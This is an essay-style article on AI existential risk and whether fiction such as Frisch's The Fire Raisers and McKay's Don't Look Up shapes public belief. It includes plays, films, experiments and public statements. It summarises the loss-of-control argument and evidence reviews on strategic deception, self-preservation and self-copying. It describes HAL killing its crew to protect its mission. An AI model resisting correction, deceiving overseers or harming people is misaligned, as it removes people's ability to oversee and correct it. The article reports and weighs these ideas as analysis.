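# Fiction, satire and public belief in AI existential risk: Don't Look Up, The Fire Raisers and the evidence on their effects

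## AI existential risk and the question of what stories do

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Scientists, company heads and campaigners have mostly warned of it through arguments in papers and open letters. Playwrights and film-makers have long depicted catastrophes that somebody saw coming. Two such works are relevant to AI risk, although neither is about AI. In Max Frisch's play *The Fire Raisers* (1958), a householder shelters arsonists, and in Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up* (2021), a society ignores a comet. Researchers have rarely tested directly whether works like these change what people believe about AI.

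### The risk and the dispute over it

Much of the concern centres on superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many leading AI companies have said they aim to build it within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Losing control of such systems need not involve a revolt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control to include cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where AI systems undermine it, provided there is no clear path to regaining it.

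The argument for concern starts with the fact that developers train AI systems against a mathematical objective rather than writing out their goals line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that such objectives often capture only part of what developers intend. A system can therefore become very capable while pursuing a slightly wrong goal. The argument also relies on what theorists call instrumental convergence, the claim that having resources, continuing to run and preventing interference are useful for almost any goal. A capable system with a wrong goal would then have a reason to resist correction, and could do so without hatred, consciousness or a body. If it also planned better than its overseers, they might not get a second chance to correct it.

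The laboratory evidence for the parts of this argument is uneven. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that would make loss of control possible, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Their overall grade was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Six of the eight properties received that grade. The two studies of self-copying contradicted each other, and the evidence on situational awareness (roughly, whether a model knows what it is and what situation it is in) leaned against models having it. The main weakness across the studies was their artificial test settings. The tests also covered models only up to mid-2025, already a generation behind the frontier, so the grade may understate what newer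 systems can do.

Many prominent people found the argument strong enough to endorse publicly. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for the world to give preventing human extinction by AI the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The first signatories listed are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head three leading laboratories, also signed. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, as well as Bill Gates and the climate writer Bill McKibben. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

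Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that a rogue AI would require a scientific advance nobody could foresee, that a "rogue human" with AI's help was likelier and nearer, and that the company heads on the list were asking for rules that would entrench their own power. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) later reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI existential risk and found bold claims with thin support, along with a habit of defining dangerous AI by human traits such as consciousness. They want attention to move to how companies and states already build and use AI. Their criticism about consciousness does not affect the argument from badly specified goals, which does not require a conscious AI, but their criticism about speculation still applies to it. The objection that rogue AI is a distant concern has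 weakened since 2023, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent one. The objection about companies entrenching their power does not depend on timing. Experts still differ greatly on how likely loss of control is.

### Dangerous machines on stage and screen

Audiences knew stories about murderous machines a century before the 2023 statement. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot", came out in November 1920 in two thousand copies and reached the stage the following January, according to *R.U.R. funguje i po sto letech*, an article in the Czech magazine Respekt. In the play, an island factory sells artificial workers to the whole world. Governments turn them into soldiers, people stop working and having children, and in the end the robots organise and kill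 everyone except one builder. They rebel because they have become more like humans, after the factory's biochemist secretly gave the newest models something close to a soul.

The computer HAL 9000 in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) runs a spaceship, has a voice and cameras but no human form, and kills most of the crew to protect the mission as it understands it. That puts HAL closer than most film machines to the modern worry about AI pursuing the wrong goals. The most relevant idea in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) is Skynet, a military computer network that has turned on humanity, but Skynet itself never appears on screen. The audience mostly watches a killer machine in a muscular human body chase a woman through Los Angeles.

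In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge examined what stories about AI have in common. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts and covers mainly the English-speaking West. The experts saw a strong tendency to give AI a human shape, partly because film needs bodies and actors. They also saw a pull towards utopia or disaster, and a plot of rebellion that runs from *R.U.R.* to the Terminator films. They noted exceptions, such as the dispersed machine that keeps humanity alive in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*. They worried that false fears would misdirect public debate, and noted that British news outlets often illustrated AI safety with a picture of the Terminator.

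Counts of films and characters support only some of the informed impressions collected in workshops. They support the impression that fictional AI tends to be embodied. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) scored 115 fictional AIs, chosen by experts and nearly half of them from Japanese works, on traits such as friendliness and physical presence. Human-like characters formed the largest group, at 40 percent. The impression that fictional AI tends to be malicious has less support, because the same group averaged 0.84 on a friendliness scale from 0 to 1. The Japanese share may explain some of this, since the Royal Society workshops had already noted that Japanese fiction more often presents AI as a friend or a tool. But a broader count also gives only partial support for malice. For Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted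 in Movies*, an analyst trained a model to classify more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. On-screen AI was the villain about half the time, a share that has barely changed in seventy years.

For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) instead used software to group passages from synopses of 113 AI films by vocabulary. The largest group, which they named "antagonist", held 27 percent of the classified text. The Terminator films dominate it, and its typical words include "grab", "gun" and "truck". *2001* fell in a group with 8 percent of the text, alongside words like "computer", "president" and "military". These are shares of text, not of films, and the chases in action films may take more text to summarise. Still, the vocabulary gives a fair idea of what viewers see in films with a hostile AI. None of the three counts recorded why the machine became dangerous,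 so the common complaint that fiction shows rebellion more often than capable software with the wrong goals remains a well-informed impression.

Stories about people who ignore a danger work differently. A comet has no goals, so the drama lies in how people respond to the warning. Because such a story contains no AI, it can neither teach viewers how AI might fail nor mislead them about it, and they must make the comparison themselves. *R.U.R.* contains both kinds of story. An essay on Common Dreams that compares the play with today's AI industry quotes a passage in which universities petition to restrict robot production, since otherwise "mankind will become extinct". The shareholders refuse to listen, and the governments order more robots for their armies.

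### What a story might change

A film or play about AI could change a viewer's thinking in several ways. It could change awareness, which means knowing that some scientists consider extinction possible, or perceived probability, which is how likely the viewer thinks extinction is. Researchers often speak of risk perception, which combines how likely and how serious a person judges a danger to be. Worry is a feeling, and it doesn't always match perceived probability, since many people would accept that disaster has a one-in-twenty chance and still not worry about it. Issue priority is the rank a person gives the problem among all those that need action. Action or policy support includes donating, voting and backing a law.

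People do distinguish between how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much priority it deserves. Lazar and colleagues allowed that recent advances perhaps made a rogue AI more probable, but denied that the danger was a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity's future. Someone can agree with that and still rank AI below rents, hospitals and many other issues. Signatures are also hard to interpret. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on its release in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It has gathered 71,390 signatures. Each signature shows support for the policy but not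 how likely the signer thinks extinction is, and some may have signed out of concern for jobs or civil liberties, which the letter also mentions.

A film can make people more worried without increasing their support for regulation, so a study that measured only worry cannot establish whether support changed.

### How researchers look for an effect

The cheapest method is the viewer comparison, in which researchers ask people whether they have seen a film, then compare the beliefs of those who have with the beliefs of those who have not. Because people choose which films to see, the two groups may have held different beliefs before anyone saw the film.

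Comparing viewers with non-viewers can be badly misleading. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 300 already worry about AI. A film about a reckless AI company draws 100 of the worried adults and 100 of the other 700, and it changes nobody's mind. A survey the next week would still find that 50 percent of viewers worry about AI (100 of 200), against 25 percent of non-viewers (200 of 800). This is a selection effect: viewers are twice as likely to worry because worried people were more likely to see the film. Researchers can adjust for traits they measured, such as age, education or politics, but a survey taken after the film cannot recover how worried people were before it.

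A before-and-after survey asks the same people the same questions before and after they encounter a message. In the invented town it would correctly show no change, because each viewer serves as his or her own baseline. But without a comparison group, it can't separate the film's effect from that of anything else that happens between the two rounds. If a frightening news story about AI came out in the same week, its effect would look like the film's. The survey is also open to demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers to match. The guess is easy when people fill in a questionnaire about AI, watch a film about AI and then get the same questionnaire again.

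In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance to see either the film or something else. If they drew 200 of the town's 1,000 names by lot, about 60 of those people, or 30 percent, would already be worried, as would about 30 percent of the remaining 800. Apart from chance differences, the groups start out alike in prior worry and in everything else, including traits nobody measured. If the gap between them afterwards is larger than chance would produce, it was caused by what they watched.

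The randomised experiment is therefore the best of the three designs for showing cause, but it has limits. Volunteers watch films they might not have chosen, often in a laboratory or alone at a screen, without friends to discuss them with afterwards. If researchers measure worry ten minutes after the film, they can't tell whether it lasts a month. Demand effects can also remain when the film's purpose is obvious. It helps to show the other group a film with an equally obvious message about an unrelated danger, so that both groups have a purpose to guess.

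## The Fire Raisers: a householder who shelters arsonists

*The Fire Raisers* is a black comedy about a respectable man who lets two arsonists live in his attic, although they barely hide what they are. The Swiss novelist and playwright Max Frisch (1911–1991) wrote it in German as *Biedermann und die Brandstifter*, and it has also appeared in English as *The Firebugs* and *The Arsonists*. The householder's name, Gottlieb Biedermann, is a joke meaning roughly "Mr Respectable", since *bieder* means upright and conventional. He has all the information he needs to save his house, which makes him a natural comparison for people who have heard the warnings about AI and carry on as before, though the comparison is weaker than it first appears.

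### From a diary sketch to the stage

Frisch had the idea ten years before the premiere. His published diary for 1946 to 1949 contains a six-page prose sketch titled "Burleske", which Matzkowski (2023), in *Textanalyse und Interpretation zu Max Frisch*, places between entries from January and April 1948. None of its characters has a name. *Max Frisch's Biedermann und die Brandstifter* (2013), a chapter in a companion to his works, points out that Frisch makes the reader the householder by addressing the reader as *du*, the familiar German "you". One morning a stranger comes to your house and you give him soup and bread. The opening, which Schneider quotes in English in *Biedermann and the Fire Raisers*, already supplies a motive. The man says he has suffered an injustice and will one day have his revenge, and you would rather he didn't take it on you.

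Frisch returned to the sketch because he needed money. Bavarian radio offered him 3,000 marks for a play and suggested that he look in his diary for a subject. He wrote the script in 1952, and the station broadcast it in March 1953. The programme for the Berliner Ensemble's *Biedermann und die Brandstifter* (2024) includes a passage from the script in which a speaker describes Biedermann as an average citizen who deserves his bad conscience but wants a good one without changing anything. The speaker says that Biedermann can only manage this by lying to himself, and that this makes him dangerous.

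The stage version opened at the Schauspielhaus in Zurich on 29 March 1958. Frisch had added a chorus of firemen and a subtitle, *Ein Lehrstück ohne Lehre*, usually translated as "a morality without a moral". One Munich critic joked that Frisch had made three pancakes out of one egg, meaning three works from the same idea. A television film followed.

According to *Biedermann und die Brandstifter*, the Schauspielhaus Zürich's programme for a later production, the theatre's first audience in 1958 sympathised with Biedermann as a defenceless victim and took the play as crudely anti-Communist. Frisch, dismayed by this misreading, wrote an epilogue that showed Biedermann and his wife in hell, as foolish as ever, and pointed to the people who had gone along with Nazism. He later cut it because it tied an open parable to one case. The episode is only an anecdote about how fiction persuades, since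 nobody surveyed the audience and it concerned Communism rather than AI. Still, the spectators seem to have fitted the story to an enemy they already feared and missed its criticism of people like themselves.

### What Biedermann decides, and why

The play takes place over four days. On the first evening Biedermann, a hair tonic manufacturer, is reading in the newspaper about another fire. Arsonists have been posing as pedlars and asking for a bed in the attic. He thinks they should all be hanged. Then his maid, Anna, tells him that a pedlar has come to see him.

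The caller, Schmitz, walks in before anyone can turn him away. He mentions that he is a wrestler, which makes Biedermann less willing to throw him out, and then flatters him. He says that other people would give him food and secretly ring the police, but that Biedermann still believes in humanity. After that, Biedermann can't ring the police without losing the good opinion he has just enjoyed. Hart (2008), in *Critical Essay on The Firebugs*, describes how Schmitz takes away Biedermann's excuses one by one. For example, Schmitz says that everyone claims to have no spare bed, and that he is used to sleeping on the floor anyway.

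In the middle of this, Knechtling, a former employee whose name suggests a servant, comes to the door. He invented the hair tonic on which Biedermann's business depends, and Biedermann fired him when he asked for a share of the profits. Biedermann tells Anna that the man should hire a lawyer or gas himself, then remembers that Schmitz is listening. Schmitz congratulates him on his humanity. Biedermann has just been brutal to one needy man in front of another and badly wants to look kind, and a night in the attic is a much smaller concession than a share of the profits. He asks Schmitz to assure him that he is not an arsonist. Schmitz laughs, and Biedermann accepts this as an answer.

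His wife, Babette, is more suspicious. She means to send Schmitz away after breakfast, but he talks about his childhood in an orphanage until she feels too sorry for him to do it. By then his friend Eisenring, an unemployed waiter, has arrived at the door.

Biedermann has his clearest chance to stop sheltering the two men when he goes up to the attic to complain about the noise and finds it full of barrels. He can tell from the labels and the smell that they contain petrol, and he angrily threatens to call the police. At that moment a policeman arrives with the news that Knechtling has killed himself, and asks what is in the barrels. Biedermann tells him it is hair tonic. Guilt explains this lie better than stupidity does. Biedermann is partly to blame for the death and the barrels are in his own attic, so he would have a lot to explain if he told the truth. The lie also makes him an accomplice,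 which he would have to confess if he later asked the police for help.

From then on, Biedermann acts out of fear. He reasons that reporting the men would make them his enemies, and then a single match would be enough, so he orders a goose and invites them to dinner. Bahr (1992), in *Max Frisch*, sees the same calculation behind his treatment of Knechtling, to whom he can be ruthless because he has nothing to fear from him. Knechtling's widow calls while the goose is cooking, but Biedermann has no time for the dead and is worrying about the table. He has Anna put away the silver and the damask cloth so that the guests will not feel poor, then has her bring everything back when it turns out that they like silver and damask.

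During the dinner, sirens sound across the city. Eisenring explains that he and Schmitz start one fire to draw off the fire brigade before they light another, and that they picked this house because it is close to the gasworks. He adds that they are arsonists, and Biedermann begs them to stop joking. When they get up to leave, Biedermann fears they think he distrusts them and asks how he can convince them that he doesn't. They ask for matches, and he hands them over. Afterwards he reassures Babette that real arsonists would have brought their own. The gasworks explode, and the fire spreads to the city.

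### The truth as a disguise

Eisenring states his method while looking for a detonator in front of his host. He ranks humour as the third-best disguise and sentimentality as the second, but says "the best and safest disguise is still the bare and naked truth", because nobody believes it. The translation comes from Residenztheater's *Biedermann und die Brandstifter*, the announcement of a Munich production that opened on 3 December 2026.

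The arsonists' openness works partly because people expect criminals to hide their intentions, so Biedermann takes an open admission as evidence that there is nothing behind it. If Eisenring had claimed that the barrels held olive oil, Biedermann could have caught him in a lie, but Eisenring gives him no lie to expose. Fiero (2022), in *The Firebugs by Max Frisch*, notes that Eisenring mentions that Schmitz is out looking for sawdust to help the fire spread, advises Biedermann to put out his cigar, and gets him to help with the fuse. Biedermann, who prides himself on his sense of humour, treats all of it as a joke.

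But Eisenring exaggerates when he claims that nobody believes the truth. Babette never finds the jokes funny, and Biedermann tells the audience before the dinner that he was suspicious from the start. According to the Munich theatre, he refuses to believe what he sees because believing it would oblige him to act. On that account, telling the truth hides the plot only from a listener who would rather not know. Because the arsonists tell Biedermann everything in a tone that allows him to laugh, he has an excuse to go on being a good host.

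### The firemen and the missing moral

Frisch's chorus of helmeted firemen parodies the chorus of Greek tragedy, which comments on events it cannot change. The firemen open the play by announcing that they are on watch and that some fires come from stupidity rather than fate. Later they block Biedermann's way and question him about the petrol. He replies that a citizen is free to think what he likes, including nothing at all, and that he smells nothing, and they remark on how quickly he has got used to the smell.

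The firemen see everything that happens but put out no fires. Some readers blame them for this, and the study guide that contains Hart's essay lists them among the play's examples of apathy. A kinder view is that a fire brigade can warn a householder but can't make him evict his guests. In either case, more warnings would not have helped. The firemen best diagnose the problem when they ask, "He who shuns change more than disaster, what can he do against disaster?"

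The play also has an expert, a professor who sits among the barrels and knows the plan, but goes along with it because he hopes to improve the world. At the end he discovers that the two arsonists burn things for pleasure. He reads out a statement in dense academic language dissociating himself from them, then takes a seat in the audience.

The subtitle refers to Bertolt Brecht, the German dramatist who wrote *Lehrstücke*, or teaching plays, and wanted theatre to change society. Frisch borrowed many of Brecht's techniques, such as letting characters address the audience, but according to Bahr he doubted that a performance had ever changed anyone's viewpoint. "Without a moral" can therefore mean that the play will not teach the audience anything, or that Biedermann learns nothing, as the dramaturg Sibylle Baschung reads it in the Berlin programme. The subtitle is not quite accurate in either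 sense, because most spectators could state a moral after seeing the play, and Frisch himself came to find the fable too didactic.

### Who the arsonists are

The timing supports the Communist reading. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, just when Frisch was writing his sketch, and the Zurich programme describes the sketch as a reaction to the event. In this reading, the householder resembles the democratic politicians who shared power with a party that meant to take all of it. The parallel is loose, because the Czechoslovak Communists had won 38 percent of the vote in 1946, more than any other party, which gave them a stronger claim to share power than Schmitz has to stay in the house.

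Eisenring's candour fits the Nazis better. Schneider points out that Hitler had set out his intentions towards the Jews in *Mein Kampf* and in speeches, but his contemporaries did not take him seriously. The discarded epilogue is further evidence that Frisch had Nazism in mind, at least by the time he wrote it. The study guide suggests that Knechtling, who gasses himself, could stand for the Jews whom the Nazis murdered. This is weaker evidence, because Biedermann, not the arsonists, drives him to his death, and does so before they have burned anything in the house.

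The evidence for the third reading, in which the petrol stands for nuclear arms, is only circumstantial. The play appeared during the Cold War, when, as Matzkowski notes, fear of the bomb was widespread, and it ends with a city destroyed by material that people had knowingly stored there. Frisch had also written about the bomb before. According to Bahr, the Great Wall in *The Chinese Wall* (1946) is an allegory for it. But nothing in the plot of *The Fire Raisers* points specifically to nuclear weapons, and nothing in it corresponds to deterrence, the main argument for keeping them.

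Bahr reports that Frisch rejected the narrow versions of the first two readings, in which the play is an allegory of the Reichstag fire of 1933 or of the takeover in Prague. Frisch suggested instead that the arsonists are Biedermann's demons, who bring out the contradictions in how he lives and does business until these destroy him. This reading gives a larger part in the story to Knechtling, the man Biedermann cheated, because the trouble starts with him.

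Directors have used this freedom in different ways. A 1968 New York production cast black actors as the arsonists and white actors as the Biedermanns, and a year later the leading actress of a German-language production there connected the play with Vietnam. Fritzi Wartenberg's staging at the Berliner Ensemble opened in November 2024 and is still running. According to the theatre's web page, its Biedermann rages against arsonists in the pub and on social media, then invites them in out of politeness, and Wartenberg herself felt caught out by the text. The Berliner's review, *‘Biedermann und die Brandstifter’*, describes the production as both funny and unsettling. A youth theatre in Graz avoided politics altogether. Jurecek, in *Der Biedermann selbst reicht die Zündhölzer*, considers this sensible and reads the play as an attack on complacency and false moralising in general. In the new Munich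 production, as Poppek describes it in *Die Biedermanns und die Kunst wegzuschauen*, the Biedermanns live in an ageing BMW among charred tree trunks and refuse to admit that they have come down in the world.

The story is adaptable enough to serve people its author would have disliked. Anyone who wants to close a border can cite the two strangers who ask for shelter and then burn the house down. The Berlin programme includes an interview with the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who objects to picturing society as a house that too many people suddenly want to enter. Her examples of known dangers that people fail to address include the ecological crisis, which has been familiar for decades. The parable can show how people avoid acting on a danger, but it doesn't help in deciding which strangers are dangerous.

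### Biedermann and AI

No one appears to have published a comparison between *The Fire Raisers* and AI, in German or in English. There is a recent German-language play about an AI in a middle-class home, Moritz Rinke's *Sophia oder das Ende der Humanisten*. A lonely professor buys a female android, has a young man remove her restrictions, and loses control of her. *Künstliche Intelligenz in den Kammerspielen*, Kurier's review of the Vienna premiere, begins with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had recently warned yet again about a super-AI. *Theaterpremiere in Oldenburg*, taz's review of a later production, describes an industry that warns ever more urgently about its own products but does not want to give up the business. That is close to the situation in Frisch's play, but the machine that Rinke's professor takes in has given no warning.

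AI developers resemble Frisch's arsonists in being open about the danger. The heads of three leading AI laboratories signed the 2023 statement on extinction and went on building, and their customers went on buying. Eisenring's principle may explain part of the response. A listener can reason that people who truly believed their product might kill everyone would stop making it, so the warning must be exaggeration or advertising. Biedermann similarly reasons that real arsonists would have their own matches. The inference about AI is more reasonable than his, but it could still be wrong, because a developer may sincerely fear the technology and build it anyway, believing that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first.

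The comparison is weakest on intention. Schmitz and Eisenring want the fire and enjoy it. AI developers say they want to prevent the disaster they describe, and a warning from someone trying to avoid a disaster calls for a different response from a confession by someone planning it. There are a few exceptions. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a former senior scientist at Google DeepMind, who said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". It also says that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". These remarks come closest to Eisenring's, and they too had few consequences. But Sutton and Page regard succession as a step in evolution, and most developers do not talk like this.

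Biedermann has no sensible reason to keep the arsonists, who give him only flattery and a better opinion of himself, whereas AI offers real help with work, medicine and research. Someone who accepts that help after weighing the danger is making a judgement, perhaps a wrong one, that Biedermann never makes. The danger is also clearer in the play. Neither the characters nor the audience can honestly doubt that the barrels contain petrol, but experts who have studied AI closely still disagree about how likely a loss of control is, so casting the public as Biedermann assumes the answer to that dispute.

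Critics of the AI companies also use the image of fire. Lazar and colleagues warned against "Prometheans" who want to profit from bringing people fire and also be trusted as the firefighters. In Frisch's play the arsonists and the fire brigade are separate groups, and the brigade has nothing to sell. Eisenring can warn Biedermann openly because Biedermann does not believe him. If these critics are right about the rules that company heads have asked for, a company that both makes the product and advises on the precautions can gain when people believe its warning.

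Biedermann's motives for sheltering the arsonists apply to AI better than the arsonists' own motives do. A government is a closer match for him than a private chatbot user, because a government can refuse, whereas the development of superintelligence would continue if any one user closed an account. A government may want to seem open to new technology, as Biedermann wants to seem humane, and it may fear that strict rules will make an enemy of a powerful company or drive it abroad. Even if nobody intends harm, it can keep making concessions, treating each as small beside the last, until it depends on systems it no longer knows how to switch off.

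## Don't Look Up: the comet film and its use as a comparison for AI

*Don't Look Up* is a satirical comedy about two astronomers who discover that a comet will destroy life on Earth and fail to get anyone to stop it. Adam McKay, who had made *Anchorman* and *The Big Short*, wrote and directed it from a story he devised with the journalist David Sirota. Netflix began streaming it on 24 December 2021, and it became the service's second most-watched film, measured by viewing in the first 28 days after release. Almost nobody in the film can check the comet's orbit, whereas Biedermann in Frisch's *The Fire Raisers* can smell the petrol in his own attic. McKay's characters have to decide whether to believe the people who can check it, and most people are in the same position when researchers warn them about AI.

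### The astronomers' obstacles

Kate Dibiasky (Jennifer Lawrence), a doctoral student at Michigan State University, finds the comet. Her supervisor, Randall Mindy (Leonardo DiCaprio), works out that it will hit Earth in about six months. The comet is nine kilometres wide, large enough to wipe out humanity. The head of NASA's planetary defence office confirms the result and takes them to see President Janie Orlean (Meryl Streep), who asks what this is going to cost her and complains that the midterm elections are coming. Mindy puts the probability of impact at 99.78 percent. Orlean's son, who is also her chief of staff, is relieved that it isn't 100, and Orlean proposes to call it 70 percent and move on. NASA already has plans for deflecting such an object, but she decides to "sit tight and assess" until after the vote.

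The astronomers take their story to a breakfast television show, whose presenters like to keep bad news light. One of them asks whether the comet could land on his ex-wife's house. Dibiasky loses her temper and walks out, and people online mock her and admire Mindy's looks. Then the head of NASA, a donor to Orlean who trained as an anaesthetist, announces there is nothing to worry about, and the newspaper that had printed the story drops it.

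Orlean acts on the comet only when she needs a distraction from a sex scandal. She launches a mission to deflect it with nuclear weapons, which the scientists give an 81 percent chance of success, and then abruptly calls off the mission. Peter Isherwell (Mark Rylance), a telephone billionaire and one of her biggest donors, has found that the comet contains $32 trillion worth of materials for electronics, or almost $140 trillion counting the other metals. He wants to break it up and collect the pieces from the sea. Nobel laureates who work for him endorse the plan, though no independent scientist has reviewed it. Mindy takes a government post and reassures the public in commercials. Dibiasky protests until the government threatens her, and ends up working in a shop.

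Once the comet is visible in the night sky, refusing to look at it becomes a political movement. The astronomers campaign under the slogan "Just look up", and Orlean tells the crowds at her rallies not to. Her supporters eventually look and turn on her, but a rival mission by Russia, India and China has blown up on take-off, and Isherwell's machines also fail. He and Orlean escape in a spaceship while Mindy has a last dinner with family and friends. Delay and greed do more damage in this story than open denial that the comet exists, since Orlean and Isherwell both accept that it is coming.

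### Climate change or any catastrophe

McKay started with the climate crisis, which he wanted to address and still laugh, he told Han (2021) in *Adam McKay Wants to Make Movies for The Now*. The idea of the comet came from Sirota, who remarked in passing that the thin news coverage of climate change was like a comet heading for Earth and nobody caring. Sherman (2021) writes in *‘Don’t Look Up’ Is the Perfect Satire for Our Current Moment* that the film raises the question of whether politicians would act on a disaster as visible and tactile as a comet. The pandemic then stopped production. McKay told Han that when he reread his script four or five months later, it seemed to be entirely about how the ways people talk to each other had been broken and used for profit.

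His collaborators describe a plainer message. In *Meet the Bernie vet and comet hunter behind ‘Don’t Look Up’* (Hiar, 2022), Sirota said the film is "about whether or not we respect science". Amy Mainzer, the planetary scientist who advised on it, hoped people in power would learn to follow scientific recommendations. When Hiar raised the complaint that a comet is too simple a stand-in for climate change, Sirota agreed that the two differ and said the allegory was about the obstacles to action.

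Matthew Yglesias thought the comet was too different from climate change to stand in for it. Climate policy, he wrote in Slow Boring's *“Don't Look Up” and the cinema of existential risk*, asks people to make sacrifices now to prevent harm that falls mostly later and in other countries. Campaigners who agree on the science still disagree about nuclear power and carbon capture. A comet arrives suddenly and threatens everyone, and nobody has to give up much to deflect it. He therefore recommended watching the film as a story about existential risk in general. He argued that ordinary politics deals with things that happen all the time, so anyone who campaigns about comets or supervolcanoes sounds weird. Mother Jones' *If You Think “Don’t Look Up” Is Just an Allegory About Climate Change*, which first appeared in Slate, makes a similar argument and names malevolent AI among the dangers the film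 brings to mind.

This wider reading lets people apply the film to AI, but viewers can learn less about any one danger from a comet that could represent many.

### Which experts to believe

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Movie Review* that the film contradicts its own moral, which he took to be that people should believe experts. In the film, the head of NASA misleads the public, Nobel laureates endorse a plan that kills everyone, and Mindy appears in commercials for it. By the end, the one scientist who has told the truth throughout is bagging groceries. A viewer who consistently applied the lesson of these events would side with a lone dissident against every scientific institution, including on vaccines and on climate change itself. The Federalist's *The Fatal Flaw of Don't Look Up* (2022) reached a similar conclusion from the political right,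 arguing that the conflict is between experts and that the public cannot tell which to trust.

An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022) partly answers this by arguing that viewers have good reason to discount the head of NASA, who isn't an astronomer. But the same test would not rule out the Nobel laureates. Mindy complains that nobody has peer-reviewed Isherwell's plan, but Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On "Don't Look Up"* that plenty of bad research passes peer review. Some of his readers thought he had picked the wrong moral, and that the film is about institutions failing in a society that cannot keep its attention on even a simple problem. The NonZero Newsletter suggested that McKay may be blaming elites who deserve the public's suspicion. Alexander was partly persuaded. This reading fits the plot better than "believe experts", although it is further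 from what Sirota and Mainzer said they wanted.

The objection matters more for AI than for climate change, because AI researchers disagree so much about the danger. Two Turing Award winners signed the 2023 statement on extinction, while other computer scientists called its priorities mistaken. A viewer persuaded by the film to trust scientists would still have to choose which ones. Alexander also complained that the film treats its question as easy, since by the end anyone can see the comet. He gave the question of when AI will match human intelligence as an example of a hard one, with clever people on both sides. Still, he ended by saying that he believes a metaphorical comet is on its way and that a real technology executive is wrong to tell people not to worry.

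Some admirers took the hostile reviews as proof of the film's point. Avent, in *Look up*, wrote that the film provokes in its audience exactly the response it criticises. Yglesias had already noted how convenient this argument is when a film mocks journalists and they then pan it. A reviewer can find the jokes heavy-handed and still think the comet should be deflected. If every objection is treated as denial, no objection could show that the film is wrong.

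### Laughter at the White House

People who worry about AI often say that they are living in the film, and they point to one White House press briefing in particular. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about the letter at the daily briefing on 30 March. The official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), gives only his first name, but Asher (2023) identified him in The Independent.

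Doocy first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre replied that a blueprint for an AI bill of rights, published the previous October, already dealt with several of their concerns, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. He then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, had warned that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just published the warning in Time. Doocy asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who complimented him on his delivery. Doocy said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She mentioned the process again, said the administration took the matter very seriously, and thanked him "for the drama". A reporter then returned to the case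 of an American journalist detained in Russia, and apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

The exchange is weak evidence of denial, though it clearly resembles the breakfast show in McKay's film. Doocy asked his question at least partly as a joke, and people laughed at his phrasing. Jean-Pierre had already given a dull but serious answer about policy. The film's astronomers had also measured the comet's orbit, whereas Yudkowsky had an argument that many of his colleagues rejected. The briefing does show how easily a claim this large, whatever its merits, becomes comic when read aloud in an ordinary setting.

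### Tegmark's asteroid

The fullest comparison between the film and AI came a month later, in Max Tegmark's *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), an essay for Time. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the president of the institute that had organised the pause letter. He asks readers to imagine that half of all astronomers give an approaching asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. People would presumably rush to deflect it. He says a 2022 survey found that half of AI researchers gave AI at least the same chance, but that the main responses were denial, mockery and resignation. He lists 13 of these responses as things people might say about the asteroid, and they fall into six kinds of claim.

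| Kind of claim | Responses on Tegmark's list |
| --- | --- |
| Superintelligence will not come, or not soon | "There is no asteroid"; "It won't hit us for a long time"; "The asteroid will stop before hitting us"; "The asteroid will almost stop" |
| It will come, but people will survive it | "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us"; "We've already taken all necessary precautions" |
| Talking about it does harm | "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems"; "Don't talk about the asteroid" |
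| Stopping would cost too much | "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable"; "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" |
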